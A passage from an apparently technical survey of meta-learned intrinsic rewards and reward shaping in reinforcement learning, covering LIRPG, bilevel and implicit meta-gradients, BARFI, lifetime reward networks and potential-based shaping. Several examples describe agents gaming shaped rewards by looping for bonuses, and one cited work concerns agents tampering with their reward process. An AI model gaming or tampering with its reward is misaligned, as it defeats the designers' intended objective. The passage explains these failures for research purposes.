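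However, the learned reward may be of little use elsewhere. The network trained on one task alongside one policy, and the algorithm always fitted it to that policy's next update. When Zheng and colleagues froze the trained networks and replayed five of the games, the learned reward for most actions varied with the situation, so the networks did more than assign each action a fixed reward. They did not test whether a new agent could learn from the finished reward.

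### One update ahead

LIRPG evaluates a learned reward by the extrinsic return right after a single policy update. A reward that encourages exploration may increase the return only after hundreds of updates, and the meta-gradient doesn't capture that delayed benefit. If the agent has not yet found any extrinsic reward, the factor $\nabla_{\theta'} J^{ex}$ is zero, apart from estimation errors, and so is the whole meta-gradient. In the boxes world with no food for the first half of life, exhaustive search found a reward function that rewards opening empty boxes, whereas LIRPG would have had nothing to learn from until the food appeared.

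The obvious remedy is to compute the gradient through more of the agent's updates. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, describe the general case, in which $\eta$ influences the policy through many successive updates. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute this gradient, needs the intermediate values of every update. Over a long training run these don't fit in memory, so researchers usually truncate the calculation after a few updates. The truncated gradient is biased because it omits the reward's effect on later updates.

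For large models, even a short window takes a lot of memory. According to *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025), a single inner update is typically enough to fill the chip's memory. The paper's method computes some derivatives forwards, alongside the update, so that the computer stores fewer values, and combines this with other ways of saving memory.

Meta-gradients are also noisy, because the agent has to estimate both factors from samples. Suppose the agent in the bandit pulls one arm once and uses that pull to estimate both factors, as LIRPG does with its episodes. If it pulls A, the factors are 0.5 and 0.47 and the estimate is 0.235. If it pulls B, the estimate is 0. These estimates average about twice the correct value, because a lucky pull raises both factors at once. Larger batches shrink this error.

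When the window covers more than one update, a change in the reward changes the policy after the first update, and with it the experience that the agent collects for the second. The exact meta-gradient contains a term for this effect, the sampling correction, which LIRPG and most other methods leave out. With a window of one update, omitting it makes no difference, because the agent collects its experience before the reward can influence it. Over longer windows, Vuorio and colleagues found that including the correction led to better solutions but made the gradient noisier. More data per inner update increased the noise, because every episode in a batch influences all the later policies and the correction has to account for each one.

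They also compared these gradients with evolution strategies, which try random variations of the learned component and need no backpropagation. Evolution strategies use little memory but need more trials as the number of parameters grows. In a test with long training runs, none of the methods was good enough to train a complex learned component.

### Bilevel optimisation

A different approach is to ask where the policy would end up if it trained to the end on a given reward. Zhang, Stadie and Ba (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

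$$\max_\eta\; J^{ex}(\theta^*(\eta)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\eta) = \arg\max_\theta\, J^{in}(\theta, \eta).$$

$J^{in}$ is the expected return under the learned reward. The problem has the same form as hyperparameter tuning, where the inner problem fits a model to training data and the outer problem picks the hyperparameters that do best on held-out data. LIRPG is the special case that replaces the fully trained policy $\theta^*(\eta)$ with the current policy after one update.

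Zhang and colleagues train a network to approximate $\theta^*(\eta)$ directly. Their policy network receives the last-layer weights of the reward network as an extra input, and these weights set the scale and offset of the units in the policy's final layer. During training they add random noise to $\eta$, so the policy learns to respond to a range of similar reward functions. The meta-gradient can then pass from the policy to the reward through this input, so they don't have to differentiate through any update.

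On the standard MuJoCo tasks, where rewards are not delayed, this method ended with higher performance than both PPO and LIRPG on every task, though it sometimes learned more slowly in the first half of training. LIRPG did not improve PPO's final performance and was at times unstable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LIRPG may work best when rewards are sparse. They also argue that the delayed tasks are a poor test of this, because they give rewards on a fixed schedule, whereas a sparse reward usually marks real progress. LIRPG's gains on the delayed MuJoCo tasks may therefore be weak evidence of how it performs when rewards are immediate or truly rare.

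It is harder to tell how much of the new method's success comes from a better reward. On Hopper, the gradient through the direct connection did better than both LIRPG's gradient and all the gradient terms combined. But because $\eta$ feeds into the policy, the outer loop can also train it on the extrinsic reward as a set of extra policy weights, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Implicit gradients and misleading hints

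Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, compute the effect of a reward on the fully trained policy without retracing the training. They start from the observation that a policy that has finished training no longer moves. Write $\Delta(\theta, \eta)$ for the direction in which the inner loop would change the weights. At the end of training, $\Delta(\theta^*, \eta) = 0$. If $\eta$ changes slightly, $\theta^*$ has to shift by just enough to keep $\Delta$ at zero, which gives

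$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\eta} = -H^{-1}A, \qquad H = \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}, \quad A = \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \eta}.$$

In the bandit example, the policy again trains on the learned reward alone, but now with a penalty of $0.05\,\theta^2$ subtracted to stop the weight from growing without limit. With both learned rewards at 0, training ends at $\theta^* = 0$, where $A = 0.25$ for arm A and $H = -0.1$. Adding one unit of learned reward for arm A would therefore eventually move the policy's weight by $0.25/0.1 = 2.5$. The meta-gradient is $0.25 \times 2.5 = 0.625$, ten times the one-step value of 0.0625. Computing the meta-gradient over ten updates would give about 65% of the full value.

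For a neural network, $H$ is too large to invert directly. Gupta and colleagues approximate the inverse with a series, much as $1/0.1$ equals $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots$. Each term uses only the final weights, so memory doesn't grow with the length of training. Cutting the series short brings back some of the short-sightedness. In the numerical example, the first five terms add up to only about 4.1, while the full sum is 10. The method also assumes that training has settled and that $H$ has an inverse.

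If the inner loop of the bilevel formulation always found the best policy, the designer could just use the extrinsic reward, as Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued for unlimited agents. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a preference for rewards that let the agent learn well with a small discount factor, so that it hardly has to look ahead. A reward of −1 in every state except the goal would not meet this criterion, because the agent receives it at every step but can't tell from it which way to go.

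Their algorithm, BARFI, is meant for designers who have a hint to offer but aren't sure that it is a good one. The learned reward combines three parts:

$$r_\eta(s,a) = \eta_1(s,a) + \eta_2(s)\, r^{ex}(s,a) + \eta_3(s)\, r^{hint}(s,a).$$

The designer fixes the extrinsic reward and the hint, while the outer loop learns the weights $\eta_2$ and $\eta_3$ and the free term $\eta_1$. If following the hint lowers the extrinsic return, the outer loop can reduce $\eta_3$ to zero or below. Gupta and colleagues tested this with good and misleading hints on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and on MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The good hints rewarded the actions of a policy known to work. The misleading hint in CartPole rewarded the actions of a very bad policy, and the one in MountainCar rewarded speed, which is only partly useful.

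| Method | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, misleading hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, partly useful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Extrinsic reward plus hint | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based shaping | 8.98 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Potential-based shaping rewards only the change in the hint from one step to the next. Its usual guarantee does not cover hints that depend on the action, like those in CartPole. BARFI was not the best method in either CartPole test, but it was the only one that did well in both.

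In a grid world test of this correction, the agent received 100 for reaching the goal in one corner, and the hint added 50 whenever the agent entered the central cell. If the two rewards are simply added, an agent can keep circling the centre to collect bonuses, which is a case of reward hacking. BARFI learned a weight that turned the bonus into a penalty. In HalfCheetah, where the extra term was a penalty for using force, all the methods learned when the penalty was at its normal size. When it was four times as large, only BARFI and a variant that differentiates through every update made progress, and the variant's memory use and computing time grew with the number of updates.

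These results are good evidence that an outer loop can reject bad advice if the extrinsic reward is right and the agent receives enough of it to reveal the harm.

### What convergence proofs assume

The experiments do not show whether such a procedure converges. Recent proofs of convergence rely on an inner loop that gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. The best policy then picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$, where $Q$ is the expected return after the action, including the bonus, and $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. In *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (2024), Yang, Gao and Yuan avoid the matrix $H$ by differentiating this formula, for tasks with a finite number of states and actions.

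Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, extend the approach to continuous tasks and to policies, such as neural networks, that may not represent the formula exactly. Their algorithm estimates how each reward parameter affects future return, using a form of temporal-difference learning that replaces the reward with its gradient. It needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ outer updates and, ignoring logarithmic factors, $1/\epsilon^2$ samples to bring the average squared meta-gradient down to $\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ takes about four times as many samples, compared with eight times as many for the best earlier method.

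The proof assumes bounded rewards, smoothly varying policies and values, and a fixed positive lower bound on every action's probability. It also assumes that the inner problem satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which means that the slope can be small only where the policy is nearly optimal. This condition is demanding. In the bandit, a policy that almost always picks B has a slope near zero but is far from optimal. Yang and colleagues point out that researchers have established only a weaker version of the condition for reinforcement learning in general. The proof also requires the trained policy to respond smoothly to small changes in the reward, without jumping to a different solution.

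Even if all this holds, a small meta-gradient means only that small changes to the reward would hardly improve it, not that the algorithm has found the best reward. If the policy network cannot represent the formula, or the value estimates are off, some error remains however long training runs. Saxena and colleagues state their result for rewards fitted to preferences between pairs of episodes, not for rewards judged by an extrinsic score. Their inner loop also makes more policy updates per reward update as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to LIRPG, which makes one policy update per reward update. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) notes that most proofs of this kind also leave out constraints on the policy, such as safety limits.

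## Passing a learned reward function from one agent to the next

LIRPG fits its learned reward to one policy on one task, so the reward may not help another agent. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues required the reward function to work for new agents, and trained it over many lifetimes. Each lifetime starts with a new agent with a random policy and a new task from the task distribution. When the lifetime ends, the experimenters discard everything the agent learned and pass only the reward function to the next agent.

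During its lifetime, the agent trains only on the learned reward, using an ordinary policy-gradient method. The designer sets the extrinsic reward, the range of tasks and the agent's learning method. The outer loop learns the reward function.

### Scoring a whole lifetime

The outer loop scores a reward function by the lifetime return. This is the sum of the extrinsic rewards that an agent collects from its first step to its last, across all its episodes:

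$$G^{\text{life}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the lifetime. The objective averages this return over random starting policies $\theta_0$, over tasks $\mathcal{T}$, and over the histories $\tau$ that can result when an agent learns from the reward with weights $\eta$:

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\, \mathcal{T}}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ G^{\text{life}} \right] \right]$$

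This is the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues, with lifetime return as the fitness measure and a neural network representing the reward function, rather than a list of candidate reward functions. LIRPG's outer loop used the return of a single episode instead of lifetime return.

The choice matters when an agent has to take a risk to learn something. One of the test worlds, Random ABC, is a small room with three objects, and an episode ends when the agent reaches one of them. A lifetime has 50 episodes. The objects' values are drawn at random at the start of each lifetime and stay fixed until it ends. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5.

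If only the present episode counts, C is the best choice, because it is worth 0.25 on average and A is worth 0. Ignoring the discount, an agent that always goes to C earns 12.5 on average over its lifetime. An agent that tries A and C once each, then sticks with the better of the two, earns an average of about 0.40 in each of the remaining 48 episodes, for a total of about 19. An outer loop that scored episodes separately would count the first trip to A as a loss.

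### A reward that depends on the past

The reward must depend on what happened in earlier episodes to get an agent to try A first and C next. Zheng and colleagues therefore compute it with a recurrent network. At every step, the network takes in the new state, the action, the extrinsic reward and a marker for the end of an episode, and outputs the learned reward, a single number. Its memory carries over from each episode to the next, so the output can depend on the agent's entire history.

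A new agent therefore still needs the extrinsic reward after the outer loop has finished, because the reward network uses it to identify the agent's task. The agent does not use it to train its policy. Without the extrinsic reward, the network could not distinguish a lifetime in which A is worth 0.8 from one in which A is worth −0.8, so it could not determine which object to favour.

### Five updates and a prediction of the rest

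The exact meta-gradient is an average over all the steps of a lifetime:

$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, G^{\text{life}}_t \; \nabla_{\theta_t} \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t) \; \nabla_\eta \theta_t \,\right]$$

$G^{\text{life}}_t$ is the extrinsic return from step $t$ to the end of the lifetime. As in LIRPG, the last factor measures how the learned reward has changed the policy, but here it covers every update since the agent's first. A lifetime can include thousands of updates, so Zheng and colleagues cut the calculation off after five. In Random ABC, the agent updates its policy every four steps, so five updates cover 20 steps. In Empty Rooms, another test environment, five updates cover 40 steps, and an episode can last 100.

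The return poses a second problem, because most of it arrives after these few updates. A second recurrent network, the lifetime value function $V_\phi$, takes in the same history and predicts the extrinsic return for the rest of the lifetime. The outer loop adds up the rewards from the $n$ steps that it has observed and uses the prediction for the remainder:

$$G^{\text{life}}_t \approx r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n V_\phi(\tau_{t+n})$$

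The value function $V_\phi$ learns by temporal-difference learning while the outer loop trains the reward. If an agent discovers that A is worth 0.8, it can collect 0.8 in every remaining episode, so a well-trained $V_\phi$ rises at once. The outer loop can then credit the trip to A immediately, even though most of the benefit comes much later. Zheng and colleagues found the value function's predictions crucial for learning rewards that work across episodes.

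The predictions make up for only part of the truncation. They cover rewards that arrive after the five updates, but the outer loop still doesn't account for any effect that the learned reward has on the policy more than five updates later. The discount also limits the outer loop's horizon. At 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. This horizon spans ten or more episodes in Random ABC, where an episode lasts at most ten steps, but it may not extend far beyond the current episode in a world with long episodes.

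Training the reward function takes far more experience than any single agent gets. Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward network 200,000 times. For Random ABC, where a lifetime lasts at most 500 steps, that came to about 250 million steps.

### Four grid worlds

| World | Episodes per lifetime | Maximum steps per episode | What the agent has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
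| Empty Rooms | 200 | 100 | Where the goal is |
| Random ABC | 50 | 10 | Which object is worth most |
| Key-Box | 5,000 | 100 | Which box is worth most, and that it takes a key |
| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | 10 | Which object is worth most at the moment |

Zheng and colleagues trained a separate reward network for each world, used it to train new agents, and averaged the results over 30 runs. They compared these agents with others that learned from the extrinsic reward alone, or from the extrinsic reward plus a standard exploration bonus, such as a count-based bonus, which is larger for states the agent has rarely visited. The comparison agents had no knowledge from earlier lifetimes, so a gain over them shows that the reward network carried useful knowledge but doesn't show that a reward function is the best way to store it.

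Empty Rooms has four rooms and an invisible goal that changes cells only between lifetimes. The agent always starts in the middle of the top-left room. The learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, then favoured going straight back to it. New agents learned faster with this reward than with the extrinsic reward or the count-based bonus. The standard bonuses also led agents to explore, but they kept rewarding exploration after the agents had found the goal, which hindered them. The learned reward could stop encouraging exploration at that point because every lifetime in training had exactly one goal.

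In Random ABC, new agents came close to the experimenters' hand-designed strategy of going to A in the first episode, C in the second, and the better of the two from then on. The experimenters treat this strategy as an upper bound, although an agent could do slightly better by skipping C whenever A turned out to be worth more than 0.5. In a lifetime they plotted, where A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1, the learned reward favoured A in the first episode. In the second, it favoured C if the agent had been to A, and A if the agent had been to C. By the third episode the agent had tried both, and the learned reward favoured A again. Trips to B brought a negative learned reward throughout.

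The policy has no memory of earlier episodes. Only the reward network tracks them, and it affects the agent only through updates to the policy.

Key-Box uses the same three ranges of values, but the objects are boxes, and the agent must pick up a key before it can open one. Picking up the key gives an extrinsic reward of 0. The agent, the key and the boxes start each episode in random places, which gives more than 3 billion possible states. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward did not learn to open any box, while agents trained on the learned reward explored almost optimally. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the learned reward captured a causal relationship between the key and the boxes. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the outer loop rewarded picking up the key because doing so helped in every lifetime, much as the earlier exhaustive search penalized thirst.

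In Non-stationary ABC, objects A and C are worth 1 and −1 and swap values every 250 episodes, while B is always worth −0.5. Agents with the learned reward recovered quickly after each swap, while the others took longer. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward turned negative for the behaviour that was still earning the highest extrinsic reward. This made the policy more random, so the agent was less committed to the object that lost its value in the swap.

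The penalty makes sense only over a longer stretch of the lifetime, because an agent that cared only about the next few episodes would have no reason to give up a sure reward of 1. But the swaps came at the same points in every lifetime, so the network could learn when to expect them. Zheng and colleagues did not report a test with swaps at irregular times.

### Without the memory or the lifetime return

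Zheng and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that received only the current step, performance dropped sharply. This is unsurprising, because a reward function without memory cannot distinguish a cell the agent has already searched from one it hasn't.

Keeping the memory but having the outer loop maximise the return of a single episode gave worse results in Random ABC, Key-Box and Non-stationary ABC. In all three, the agent has to try objects that may be bad, and the episode ends as soon as it tries one, so the benefit can come only in later episodes. Using the lifetime return made less difference in Empty Rooms, probably because an agent that searches a new room may find the goal in the same episode.

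### What to do and how to do it

An outer loop could have stored this knowledge in a policy instead of a reward function. Zheng and colleagues argue that a reward captures what an agent should try to achieve, while a policy captures how to act. A policy takes effect at once, whereas a reward takes effect only as the agent learns from it. But the reward should remain useful when the right actions change and the goal does not.

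If a robot in the five-cell corridor has its motors wired in reverse, a policy that picks "right" in every cell sends it out by the wrong exit. A reward for each step towards the right-hand exit still gives the correct signal, so a robot trained on it from scratch learns to pick "left".

The experimenters first compared the two approaches with nothing changed. On the same worlds, they trained policies with MAML, which learns starting weights, and with RL², which learns a policy with a memory. Both did well from the first episode because they had already learned to get around. Agents with the learned reward began by acting at random, but they eventually overtook MAML and ended at about the level of RL². Over the lifetime as a whole, RL² did better.

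Then they changed the agent. All of these tests took place in Random ABC:

- In one test, they reversed the controls, so that left became right and up became down. The learned reward still trained new agents well. MAML and RL² did poorly, because their policies had strong habits from the original controls.
- In another, they gave new agents four extra actions for moving diagonally. The learned reward was still useful, though no agent had used such moves while the outer loop was training it. A policy from MAML or RL² has no outputs for the extra moves, so the experimenters could not test one.
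- They also replaced the learning algorithm. The reward had come from lifetimes of actor–critic agents, but it worked for agents that used Q-learning, which has no separate policy network to update.

The reward network receives the agent's actions as well as its states. The experimenters say it transfers to new actions because its rewards depend on changes of state, not on which action caused them.

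These results support the distinction, but the test with reversed controls was especially hard for RL². RL² learns to adapt to whatever varies between its training tasks, and the controls were the same in all of them. If half the training lifetimes had used reversed controls, it might have learned to check them in the first few steps. The change of learning algorithm is stronger evidence, because a different kind of learner cannot use a policy with a built-in way of adapting. The evidence is still limited, since the room measured 5 by 5 cells and the goals stayed the same in every test.

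Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent and its reward network together form a system that, like the RL² network, takes in experience and changes its behaviour. In RL² the outer loop learns the entire system, while in their method people supply the policy-gradient update and the outer loop learns the rest. Because the reward is a separate part with a standard role, an experimenter can detach it and connect it to another learner.

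### Learning the reward without meta-gradients

The method still depends on differentiating through the agent's updates, which takes a lot of computation and forces the truncation. *Black box meta-learning intrinsic rewards for sparse-reward environments* (Pappalardo, Ramele and Santos, 2024) avoids this step by treating the reward network as a reinforcement-learning agent. The network observes the other agent's experiences, its actions are the rewards it gives that agent, and it maximises the extrinsic reward that the other agent later earns.

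During meta-training, the network outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which the program draws the learned reward. If the agent does better after training on a certain draw, PPO makes similar outputs more likely in similar situations. For the two-armed bandit, LIRPG used a formula to calculate how the policy would respond to a higher reward for arm A. This method would instead try slightly different rewards for arm A, let the agent learn from them, and count how often it then picked A. The outer loop treats the agent's learning as a black box, another unpredictable part of the environment.

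The agent updates its policy only every 2,000 steps, so a learned reward has no effect until the next update. When the outer loop assigns credit for a learned reward, it therefore skips all extrinsic rewards that arrive before that update.

The black-box approach needs less computation per outer update than meta-gradients and works with any inner algorithm, including non-differentiable ones. Pappalardo and colleagues use PPO in both loops, while meta-gradient methods usually use a simpler update in the inner loop. The black-box approach is probably noisier, because it has to estimate the effects of the policy update by trial and error, while a meta-gradient uses the update's known formula. Pappalardo and colleagues did not compare the two approaches experimentally, so it remains unclear which learns better rewards from the same amount of data.

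The tests used Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. Three sets of tasks each covered one skill: reaching a point, closing a door or pressing a button. Each set had 50 variations for meta-training and 50 new ones for testing, with the goal or the object in different places. The agent received no information about the goal's position and had to infer it from experience.

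Every test began with a random policy and allowed 4,000 steps of learning over eight 500-step episodes, with just two rounds of policy updates.

The experiment uses two extrinsic rewards. The shaped reward, which people wrote for the benchmark, gives frequent feedback on how the arm is doing. The outer loop used it to score the reward network during meta-training. The sparse reward is −0.2 at the end of a failed episode and, after a success, a number that is higher the sooner the arm succeeds. Success halfway through the episode gives 0.65. Of these two rewards, the reward network received only the sparse one, in both training and testing. So, as in the grid worlds, a new agent still needs some extrinsic reward, but it no longer needs the shaped reward.

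Pappalardo and colleagues plotted how often the arm succeeded but gave no percentages. The plots show a clear order: agents with the learned reward succeeded most often, agents trained directly on the shaped reward came second, and those trained on the sparse reward made little or no progress. The learned reward worked as well on the new variations as on those from meta-training.

The learned reward's advantage over the shaped one is impressive because the network had no access to the shaped reward at test time. But the agents that trained on extrinsic rewards started without help from earlier tasks, and eight episodes is very little for an ordinary learner. The comparison shows that a learned reward can speed up learning in the first few thousand steps. Agents trained on the shaped reward might catch up with longer training, and Pappalardo and colleagues suggest longer lifetimes as one extension.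 They trained each meta-learning method from scratch only three times because of the computation required.

A harder test used ten kinds of task for meta-training, such as opening a door or putting a ball through a basket, and five different kinds for testing, such as pulling a lever or opening a drawer. The learned reward improved the random policies somewhat, but success rates on the new kinds of task stayed very low. Ten kinds of task may be too few to learn how to measure progress on a new kind, such as pulling a lever. Adapting to a new goal position is easier because only the place the arm should reach changes, and a network trained on 50 positions can generalise to others.

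In a variant of the same experiments, the network output an advantage for each action instead of a reward. An advantage is a direct score of how good the action was, which PPO normally computes from rewards and value estimates. Learned advantages did slightly better than learned rewards, though the difference was statistically significant only for pressing a button and for the ten kinds of training task. Pappalardo and colleagues also ran RL² and a simplified MAML on the benchmark. As in the grid worlds, both acted sensibly from the start. This time MAML did better than RL², and it carried over to some extent to the new kinds of task. For the most part, neither method improved from one episode to the next.

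Comparing these success rates with those from other papers is risky. *Meta-World+* (2025), an overhaul of the benchmark, found that many undocumented changes to it over the years make published results hard to compare fairly.

### Later tests

There appears to be no direct replication from 2025 or 2026 of the four grid-world experiments, and no test of the same method on a much larger scale. Some recent work is relevant to parts of the claim.

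Transfer to new learners has also worked in other environments. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) describes reward networks for several small control tasks and for HalfCheetah. For most tasks, the experimenters trained ten networks and used each to teach ten agents. The networks did not depend on the agents' exact learning rate or discount factor, and they also taught kinds of agents that were not used to train them. But on CartPole and on Cliff Walking, a grid world with a cliff, some variants first taught good policies and then made them worse as training continued.

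This points to a risk in any reward that stays fixed after the outer loop ends. While the outer loop runs, it can correct a learned reward that misleads agents. Afterwards, an agent that trains only on the learned reward keeps following it, even if its extrinsic return falls. A long lifetime also gives the agent more time to find behaviour that the network overrates. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) considers the transfer of searched rewards together with tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward or with that process's input.

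*Meta-learning Adaptive Intrinsic Reward Weighting for Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ziki, 2025) avoids the truncation by using evolution strategies. The outer loop makes pairs of small, opposite changes to a recurrent network, trains a separate agent with each version, and moves the network towards the versions whose agents earned more extrinsic reward. It counts reward over each agent's whole training, so it doesn't have to cut off or predict any part of the lifetime. However, the network learns much less, because a standard curiosity method supplies the extra reward and the network sets only its weight at each step, between 0 and 1. The agent trains on the sum of the extrinsic reward and the weighted extra reward, so it still needs the extrinsic reward throughout.

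Ziki trained the network on two grid-world tasks, unlocking a door and crossing an empty room, and tested it on two unseen tasks. In one, the agent had to fetch a key and go through a door to a goal, in grids of four sizes. In the other, it had to pick up an object from behind a locked door. At the end of training, agents with the learned weights earned more extrinsic reward than agents with standard curiosity methods in every test. The 2020 experiments used each network on a narrower range of tasks, all variations of a single world.

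A reward network also requires every agent to supply input in the same format, so one trained on a 5 by 5 room cannot be used to train a walking robot. Alet and colleagues, whose work Ziki reviews, avoided this problem by searching for short programs instead of network weights. They picked programs that made agents visit many different cells of a grid world, then used them to reward agents in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and in the MuJoCo tasks Ant and Hopper. There the programs did about as well as human-designed curiosity methods and better than constant bonuses. But their rewards did not fade as the agent learned, whereas the network in Empty Rooms stopped rewarding exploration once the agent had found the goal.

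## Learning a shaping reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

It is more cautious to keep the extrinsic reward and add a shaping reward, only to speed up learning, than to train on a learned reward alone. The shaping reward can still change which policy is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out what form it must take to avoid this.

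### A bonus that pays for walking in circles

Take the five-cell corridor again, with a reward of 1 for leaving by the right-hand end and a discount of 0.9. Suppose the designer adds 0.5 for every step to the right. A robot that walks straight out from C now has a return of

$$0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.81 \times 1.5 \approx 2.17.$$

A robot that alternates forever between stepping right to D and back to C collects 0.5 on every second step, for a return of $0.5/(1-0.81) \approx 2.63$, so the best policy no longer leaves the corridor. With a bonus of 0.1, leaving would still be better. With no discounting, any positive bonus would make the loop's return grow without limit.

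This has happened in practice. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

The remedy is to charge the agent for going back. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and let the shaping reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ be

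$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In the corridor, let the potential be 0 in A and rise by 0.5 per cell to 2 in E, with 0 outside either exit. The step from C to D now brings a bonus of $0.9 \times 1.5 - 1 = 0.35$, and the step back brings a penalty of 0.6. The looping robot's return is −1.00, while the robot that walks straight out gets −0.19. The gap is 0.81, the same as under the extrinsic reward alone.

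### The proof, and a condition on endings

Consider an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. The shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every state in between appears twice with the same weight, once with a plus sign when the agent enters it and once with a minus sign when the agent leaves, so these terms cancel. The agent has no influence over $\Phi(s_0)$, because it doesn't choose where it starts. In an episode that never ends, the final state's term shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return from a given start then falls by $\Phi(s_0)$, so the policies keep their ranking, the best one remains the best, and a nearly optimal one stays nearly optimal.

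Ng and colleagues also proved that a shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in at least some environments. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to use another kind of bonus, such as the 0.1 in the corridor, without changing the best policy.

Most training uses episodes that end, so $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ does not vanish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has an extrinsic reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has an extrinsic reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, entering the first yields $1000\gamma$ in total and entering the second yields $100 + 10\gamma$. For any discount above about 0.1, the agent therefore prefers the first state, even though its extrinsic reward is lower.

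The potential must therefore be zero wherever an episode ends, even if a time limit cuts the episode off. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue through it. Without discounting, any fixed number would also work, because it would add the same amount to every episode's total reward.

### The ideal potential is a perfect prediction

The theorem leaves the choice of $\Phi$ open. Ng and colleagues suggested the optimal value function $V^*$, the expected return of an agent that acts as well as possible. In the corridor, $V^*$ is 0.729 in B, 0.81 in C, 0.9 in D and 1 in E. With these potentials, a step right from C gives a total reward of $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.81 = 0$, and a step left gives $0.9 \times 0.729 - 0.81 \approx -0.15$. The final step out of E also gives 0, because the reward of 1 equals the return predicted in E.

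The same holds in any task, on average over chance outcomes. The best action in each state earns a reward of 0, and every worse action earns a negative reward. So the agent can detect a mistake from the next reward, however far away the extrinsic reward is.

The shaped reward $R + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$ is also the temporal-difference error, calculated with perfect predictions, so a good potential is a reward prediction used for shaping. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial value estimates include the potential. Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints into the initial estimates therefore has much the same effect as potential-based shaping.

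An agent that already knew $V^*$ would have little left to learn, so this ideal doesn't help with a single new task. It becomes useful when tasks come from a distribution and a network can learn values on some of them and predict values on others.

### Learning a potential from many tasks

Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, did this with an adaptation of MAML. Their network has two outputs, a value $V(s)$ for the state and an advantage $A(s,a)$ for each action, which combine into the estimates that Q-learning needs:

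$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \max_{a'} A(s,a').$$

Subtracting the largest advantage makes $V(s)$ equal the highest $Q$-value in state $s$, so once Q-learning has found the correct values for a task, $V(s)$ equals the task's $V^*(s)$.

The designer fixes the extrinsic reward and the range of tasks. In the inner loop, the network takes one Q-learning step on a task, and the outer loop adjusts the network's starting weights. In the 2019 version, the outer loop moved these weights so that the network's estimates before the step came closer to its estimates after it. *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2021), the revised version, uses the usual MAML objective and minimises the Q-learning error that remains after the step. In both versions, the outer loop measures how good the predictions are, not how fast an agent learns from the shaped reward.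 The lifetime-return method, by contrast, scored the extrinsic reward that agents earned.

On a new task, an experimenter can freeze $V$ and use it as the potential for a new agent, which may have a different set of actions. If the actions are the same, the agent can instead keep the whole network and alternate between improving the advantages using the shaped reward and moving $V$ towards the new task's values. In either case the agent still needs the extrinsic reward, because shaping only adds to it.

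The first tests used CartPole with poles between 0.25 and 5 units long. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up, up to a total of 200. On 40 unseen pole lengths, the median return reached 200 after four gradient steps, compared with eight for ordinary MAML adaptation from the same starting weights. The frozen potential also helped agents that could push with any amount of force, although the network had trained with only two possible pushes. Without the potential, these agents' returns at first dropped below 25.

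Zou and colleagues prove that the error in the first of the two alternating updates equals the ordinary Q-learning error on the unshaped reward, much as Wiewiora's result would suggest. The two methods differ in which output each step adjusts. The faster learning compared with MAML may therefore come from updating values and advantages separately, not from new information in the shaping reward.

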